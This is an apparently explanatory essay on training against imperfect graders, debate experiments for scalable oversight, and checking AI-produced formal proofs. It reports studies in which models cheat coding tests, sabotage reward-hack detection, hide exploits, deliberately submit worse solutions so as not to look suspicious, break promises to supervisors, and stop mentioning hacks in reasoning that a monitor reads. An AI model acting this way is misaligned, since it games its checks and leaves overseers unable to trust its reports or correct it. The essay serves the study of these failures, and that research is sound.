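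The programming task shows that a reward can predict people's verdicts well and still be a bad target for training. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, out of an average of 34 per problem. The judges' verdicts correlated with this reward (0.59) almost as strongly as with each other (0.63), and more strongly than with true correctness (0.49). A reward model that imitated the judges more closely would not have removed the problem, because the judges also tested programs with only a few simple tests.

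However, these judges were weak from the start, approving over 40% of the wrong answers about the passages. The models may also have had little room to become more accurate, and a small model that can't solve a problem can score only by sounding right. Being right might be easier for a stronger model, so the experiment does not show that every judge's errors will grow this way.

Wen and colleagues tested one proposed defence, a probe that had detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the errors that RLHF had produced, the probe did no better than chance. Other methods that researchers have tested only on model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a flaw) could fail in the same way.

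### What spread from cheating on coding tests

Confident prose has no effect on a program that checks code, but a model can still find ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examines what else a model learns when it cheats in this way. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat, such as making the test program exit early with a success code. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks where cheating worked.

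The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to coding tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When they asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. RLHF on ordinary chat conversations made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

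Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and explicitly allowing the cheating through inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the harm came less from the cheating than from what the model inferred about itself when it cheated against its developers' wishes.

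The researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked vulnerable tasks, so the study does not show how often ordinary training has these effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from newer models that nobody had prepared in this way. The evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Using its standard agent set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

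Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which interventions like inoculation prompting could hide misalignment that still appeared in certain contexts.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI also ran the experiment in which o3 increasingly favoured its grader. They wanted to distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers' intentions. Telling a model what its grader prefers is a poor way to do this, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

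They changed the model's beliefs instead. One test was whether the model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership when the two disagree about quotation marks in code. For each side's preference, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treated the preference as a fact. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader likes double quotation marks and the leadership likes single ones, and a second copy on the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks, and the difference between them showed whose preference mattered more.

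The two sides have to conflict. Otherwise, a model that learned only what its grader likes might infer that users like the same thing and adopt it for their sake. In early tests without a conflict, the method could not show which authority a model had learned to please.

In the most important test, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues compared two checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

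| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents, so documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task changed that rate little. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

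They also tested harmless choices of coding style at four points in the training run, using 36 retrained copies of the model at each point. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew during training relative to that of users, the leadership and a fictional European law. The outcomes of conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little, so the later checkpoints had probably not just become better at learning from documents. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain in the other two.

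They checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety laboratory, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. When the documents switched which style the grader liked, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted its style towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

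This is good evidence that the late o3 checkpoint cared about its grader, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on checkable tasks, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be ambiguous in this way, because they had to revise their own documents and training many times to get reliable results.

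### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers often detect cheating by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

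During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in hacking terms would therefore have misled anyone who used it to judge whether the penalty was working.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the hacks that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty therefore mostly reduced how much the model wrote about hacking, and did not stop it from hacking.

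Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This supports the explanation that the penalty made the model stop writing about hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This remedy is easy to apply, but it only preserves a way to notice hacking, so the developer still has to improve the grader.

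### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt that varied training prevents exploitation, even though a trick that fools one grader often fails with another. It introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be confident prose or a habit of reasoning about the grader.

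*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to small language models. If training copies each reply in proportion to its reward, then

change in a trait's average level = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose 20% of reports are written in confident prose and score 0.7 on average, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance between confident prose and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032 and the average reward is 0.54, so the share of confident reports rises by about 6 percentage points, to 26%. The calculation would be the same if confident reports scored higher only because they were better researched. A trait can therefore spread merely because it accompanies something the grader rewards.

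In the experiments, the formula closely matched how traits spread or declined. A trait that appeared in none of the replies could not spread, however well it would have scored. So reward-seeking must appear at least occasionally before training can select for it.

Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training and can earn reward either through a habit that works in only one environment or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. At first, the model is 1,000 times as likely to use the habit as the general strategy.

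Each round adds 0.1 to the logarithm of the local habit's weight but only 0.01 to that of the general strategy, because the model seldom uses the general strategy. With 10 environments, each local habit gets 100 rounds and gains 10. The general strategy gains 0.01 in each of the 1,000 rounds, which also adds up to 10, so the local habit remains 1,000 times as likely. With 100 environments, each local habit gets only 10 rounds and gains 1, while the general strategy still gains 10. That difference of 9 multiplies the general strategy's relative odds by e⁹, or about 8,100, so it becomes about eight times as likely as the local habit.

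An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same hypothesis, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. In the model, each tenfold drop in the initial rate of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

The prediction depends on the total amount of training staying fixed, because a developer who gave every new environment as much practice as the old ones would also strengthen the local habits. It also compares reward-seeking only with narrow habits. Variety could favour general skill too, since knowing how to assess a clinical trial is useful for many reports. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a system that correctly predicts its graders can score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. Adding environments separates the two only if the graders reward them differently.

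### Better graders and behaviour that generalised well

Some graders become harder to exploit once researchers see how a model is exploiting them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then for its verdicts on models with planted behaviours. It exploited both rewards, learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

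They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model. This reward was more robust, perhaps because an unsupported claim is easier to spot next to another account of the same evidence. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, such models made up half of the training.

That auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the training did not reward realism directly. So a proxy can remain useful under training, and training on it can even improve something it leaves out. But Rosu and Wang had planted the behaviours that the auditor was looking for, so they could check whether it had found them. The ministry would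 find it harder to notice if its grader was failing.

Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training tasks, as misbehaviour did in Anthropic's experiment. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the models improved on a range of alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with the open model gpt-oss-20b, which improved in areas outside its training and better resisted prompts meant to give it a harmful persona.

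The results were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data were not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve. Even in the strong result, the model may have become more truthful in general, or it may have learned what graders of truthfulness look for. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model can score well on alignment tests too.

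The evidence so far supports the sceptics' claim that training can enlarge a grader's errors without anyone intending it. This has happened with both human raters and automatic tests. The evidence does not show that it must happen. The outcomes depended on whether exploiting the grader was easier than doing the task, and the researchers who fixed the problem had some way to notice the exploitation.

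### Behaviour under a grader and the goals behind it

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, warns against confusing reward hacking with *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on it. A simulated boat that learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing its race was hacking its reward but not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A model might instead consider making a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers, predict that a grader would notice, and solve the task properly. That model is seeking reward, even though it behaves as the developers wanted.

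We can therefore learn little about goals from the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their models may have learned to write convincing arguments without learning that people would rate them. We can learn more from the o3 experiment, which changed what the model believed about its grader and measured the effect on its behaviour. The late checkpoint broke only 9% of its promises when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it in that condition might have concluded that it valued honesty, even though much of its good behaviour depended on what it thought would score well.

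Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Altering the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned.

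However, a model may not have a single goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing models in terms of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. Particular contexts can activate these patterns, and training can strengthen or weaken each one. On this account, the report-writing system could think about its grader when a request looks like a training task, and about the reader's needs when it does not. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and do not assume that a model that seeks reward when coding will also do so in conversation.

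The method also cannot show why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might have some other aim and seek approval so that developers do not modify it. In either case, it would follow the grader while the grader could affect what it wanted, but a model with another aim would have no reason to continue once the grader could no longer affect that aim.

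## Does debate make weak judges more accurate in experiments?

Debate can only correct a judge's mistakes if she decides more accurately after hearing an opposing debater. To test this, researchers need questions whose answers they already know but which the judge could not easily answer alone. They therefore take ordinary questions and handicap the judge, either by withholding information from her or by pairing her with more skilled debaters.

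In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls this design *sandwiching*. Researchers can measure whether a non-expert with AI help reaches an expert's accuracy, but they can't test an expert with AI help for superhuman accuracy because nobody has the correct answers to check against. If the non-expert succeeds, that is some evidence that AI help would also make experts more accurate on questions beyond their own ability.

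The most common task uses science fiction stories from a dataset called QuALITY. The debaters read a story of several thousand words, and the judge has to answer a question about the story without reading it. Most people given only 45 seconds with a story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The debaters can show the judge short quotes from the story, which software marks as genuine.

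### What debate has to beat

Researchers compare debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called *consultancy*, a single system argues for one answer and the judge can usually question it. In the original form of consultancy, the experimenters make the system defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where a model may learn to give answers that sound right to a judge who cannot tell whether they are right.

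Whether debate appears to help can depend on which kind of consultant it is compared with. Suppose a judge accepts whatever answer a consultant argues for 90% of the time. If the consultant defends the wrong answer in half the cases, the judge is right 50% of the time, because she accepts 90% of the correct answers but rejects only 10% of the wrong ones. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is right 74% of the time. A debate that brought her to 70% would make her more accurate than the first consultant did, but less accurate than the second.

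Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things. Consultancy with assigned answers shows how well the judge copes with a system that is often dishonest. *Open consultancy*, where the system picks the answer, is closer to how the ministry would use its report-writing system. Neither shows whether the judge needed help, so researchers also have to test her alone, especially when she can see all the evidence.

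### Judges who cannot read the story

In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about QuALITY stories. Michael and colleagues tried longer debates between people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round penalized her about as much as lowering her final probability for the right answer from 83% to 80%. She therefore had a reason to continue only while she was still learning something.

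In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with AI debaters. The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers.

| | Human debaters, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | AI debaters, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | not tested | 60% | 48% |
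| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |

Debate did better in all three cases. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates also took only 68% as long as consultancies. However, when they used GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or at deceiving, or that they had not prompted it well.

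Their analysis of the judges' mistakes suggests that stronger debaters would widen the gap. In 46% of the mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and better debaters would miss fewer. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do more often.

Khan and colleagues tested this prediction. They had each model write up to 16 versions of an argument and used another model, which had not seen the story, to pick the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The debaters' specified objective was to win the judge's approval, and pursuing it helped the judge find the truth, at least under optimisation as light as choosing the best of 16 versions.

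In his talk, Michael says the consultancy half of this result is flawed because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so its accuracy could not rise much above 50%. In a follow-up led by Samuel Arnesen, Michael and his colleagues trained a better-calibrated judge and also trained the debaters. Debate was again the only method in which stronger arguers made the judge significantly more accurate.

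These experiments are less informative about a judge who has the evidence but cannot assess it. A debater who quotes the decisive line of a story gives the judge information she didn't have, and debate helps less when she can read the story too. This suggests that debate could help the adviser learn about contrary studies that the report-writing system found and left out. The experiments provide less evidence about whether debate could help her with a statistical appendix that she can read but not understand.

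### Judges who can see everything

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, but the gains were smaller than with stories hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone. Michael says the team also got no positive results on closed-book exam questions.

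In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposed an explanation for such mixed results. Its experiments use 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and argues for it. A critic, the same model in another role, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct.

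The judge's verdict serves as a reward label, so a solution receives a reward only if the judge approves it. The experiments measured how accurate these labels were but did not train a model on them. They compared debate with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic, so nobody had to defend an answer they believed was wrong.

Accuracy would be a poor measure here. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 70% of the time but catches no mistakes. The experiments therefore use *macro-F1*. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines precision, the share of those verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of such cases that the judge finds:

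F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 for the first and 0 for the second, so her macro-F1 is only 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate, in points | Correct verdicts in which the judge made its own check, consultancy → debate |
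|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but remained clear.

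In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces faulty reasoning. On code, judges did not do as well with a second consultant as with a critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit.

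Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge was when shown the solution alone. In the last two pairings, they were about equally good, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage was not enough for debate to succeed.

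Second, the judge had to check the critic's objection. The successful judges worked through the problem themselves in nearly all their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge worked through it much less often once a critic had spoken, and mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. Similarly, an adviser who hears that the fourth trial found 16% can look up the number or merely note that the critic disagrees with the writer.

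Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, so debate may simply work better with stronger models.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. One independent critique may therefore be enough, which would reduce the cost of labelling. The result is less encouraging for the theory of debate, which relies on the later statements to lead a judge to the one point she can settle.

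### Training against a judge with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with an AI judge in place of people), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a policy trains on a judge's labels. More accurate labels on a fixed set of answers do not show this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to supply the reward.

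In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each problem, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90% of cases by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments gradually shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

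With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked correctness for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and direct training. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so they need a method whose accuracy does not collapse if training continues too long.

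But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

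Another experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised the judge's accuracy nearly to that of the ordinary judge with a single critique. Rebuttals may therefore help very weak judges, or help during training, even though they added nothing in the May 2026 experiments.

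Other ways of helping the judge worked badly. Rosu and Wang found that comparing two investigations gave their auditor a more robust reward, but in this experiment the solver exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, training with debate made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues note that this model had little room to improve on the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted the length of its reasoning.

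### People and models as judges

People may use a debate differently from the AI models that replace them as judges in some experiments. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. The debates were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each person judged once. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

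After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate therefore helped people with questions outside their expertise, but their accuracy was still only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. Their accuracy on a related question that the debate had not covered also improved, but too little to distinguish from chance.

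Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Both started with far more knowledge of these topics than the human judges had, so there were fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right answers it could change to wrong ones.

Groups of people did better still, with weighted voting raising their accuracy from 46% to 65%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved on a single one. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups. These results are a problem for plans to save human time by using many copies of one model as judges.

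### What happens as the gap grows

So far, the overseer and the system it judges have been fairly close in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict what happens as they move apart. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist a system working against it. In one game, the overseer judges a debate. In another, it looks for a flaw that someone has deliberately added to a program. They then rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess:

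P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score)/400))

With equal scores, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven.

A developer might do better by climbing in steps. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose the final system is g points more capable in general than the first overseer, and the game gives the overseer an advantage of a points when both sides are equally capable. In the simplest version of the model, where a point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides, n equal steps give

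P(every step succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]^n

When a = 400 and g = 400, one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of a smaller gap. If g doubles to 800, the best plan has four steps and succeeds only 33% of the time. Nested oversight therefore slows the decline in success as g grows but does not prevent it.

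Using the scores they measured, Engels and colleagues estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points that ranged from 9.4% in a wargame to 51.7% in debate. The debate rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Debate's lead over the other games is therefore misleading, because a random player almost never wins those.

More encouragingly, on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. But the debate tests used only 20 questions from each of four datasets. The model of oversight also assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently, which would not hold if overseers inherited each other's blind spots.

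### Looking for flaws in research

A developer who uses AI for safety research needs to know whether the results are sound. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tested debate on this problem in November. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, which is based on nine existing pieces of AI safety research. Each case is either the original code or a version that someone has subtly altered to make the research unreliable. People find it hard to tell the two apart.

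The researchers scored each method by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a judge's suspicion scores separate flawed projects from sound ones, without setting a cutoff for flagging a project. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed project gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose three flawed projects score 90, 60 and 40, and three sound ones score 70, 30 and 20. The flawed project scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

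Debate brought little or no benefit over a single judge. Yudelson and colleagues had more success when they had many agents look for different, narrowly defined flaws in parallel. This method's AUROC was about 0.09 higher than the single judge's, meaning it would rank the flawed project higher in about nine more of every hundred pairs of one flawed and one sound project. However, the difference was within the noise, because the test had nine flawed and nine sound projects, and moving one flawed project from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.11.

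The note describes work in progress, so it does not refute the positive results. Its result still matters because debate failed to help on the task closest to real oversight, where the judge can read everything but may not know where to look. The May 2026 experiments suggest this may be because a critic that is no better than the judge at spotting flaws has little to add. Assigning each agent one kind of flaw to look for might help, since it may then notice something that a general reader would miss.

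Splitting up the work also has risks. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Similarly, twenty agents could each approve one section of the vaccine report without any noticing that two sections rely on incompatible assumptions.

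### From questions with answers to questions without them

Improving the debaters in these experiments did not require knowing the correct answers. Khan and colleagues selected arguments by how persuasive they were, and Kenton and colleagues trained their models on the judge's votes. A developer could therefore use the same procedures on questions that nobody can answer. The accuracy figures are evidence that this would often work better than having a single system argue for an answer, particularly when the judge lacks evidence that a debater can quote.

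However, researchers chose the questions because they had clear answers. For the hidden stories, they kept only questions that every reader with enough time had answered the same way. A quote or a calculation can settle a debate about such a question, but a debate about what two hundred mixed studies imply for the next decade may end with two plausible readings of the same evidence. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when a question has no objective answer.

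A developer would also find it harder to notice when debate had stopped helping. Some failures would still be visible, such as a critic that wins nearly every time by writing at great length. But there was no obvious sign that the gpt-oss judge had gained nothing from its critic. The researchers discovered this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. A developer would need correct answers even to check in advance whether the critic was better than the judge.

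In his talk, Michael adds that a judge who reliably finds the truth still may not know what people want. Someone's instructions may leave out part of what they want, and they might want something different after thinking about it. Debaters would also have to know a person's values to know which arguments matter to that person. Two debaters could establish how many severe malaria cases the vaccine prevents without settling whether the ministry should spend the same money on bed nets instead.

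The ministry could still learn something by testing its own adviser and critic on reports about old vaccines. If the adviser approved fewer bad reports after hearing the critic, and checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them, she would have some reason to use debate for the new report. That reason would be stronger for disputes about what a trial found, since the old reports also contain those, than for forecasts of how well the vaccine will work in ten years.

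## Can work with no answer key be checked?

Until November 2026, nobody had an answer key for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians could still check a proof of it, because a valid proof settles a question whether or not anyone knew the answer beforehand. Formal proof is the strongest kind of checking available, but a computer does only part of it. People must do the rest, and that part also causes trouble for the vaccine report.

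### Seventeen million lines of proof and twenty lines to read

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results behind the theorems and found no errors.

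These checks work even if nobody understands the proof. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements it did not fully prove.

A proof might in principle exploit a bug in the kernel, much as a policy exploits a mistake in a grader. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, and that some wondered whether AI agents might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a new checker anyway, and a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this checker and several others accepted Alpöge's proof.

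These checks establish that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that person must read. The most important line concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and gives another. It states that s has a real part of ½ wherever the function is zero, with separate clauses excluding the negative even numbers and the number 1. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2.

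Loeffler first announced a version without the clause about 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, assigns it an arbitrary one, about −0.977. As Loeffler and Stoll explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a value of 0 would have made this version false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The omission did no harm because the value was not 0.

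### Proofs of the wrong statement

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean compiles without errors but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

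Nobody can prove a false statement, so people would notice this mistake when every attempt at a proof failed. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to exclude zero but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would not apply to any numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. An AI rewarded for every proof that compiled would earn as much for this one as for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

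Readers can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases, the code does not contain the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who heard only that the code compiled could easily assume the main theorem had been checked. In one case, the paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead.

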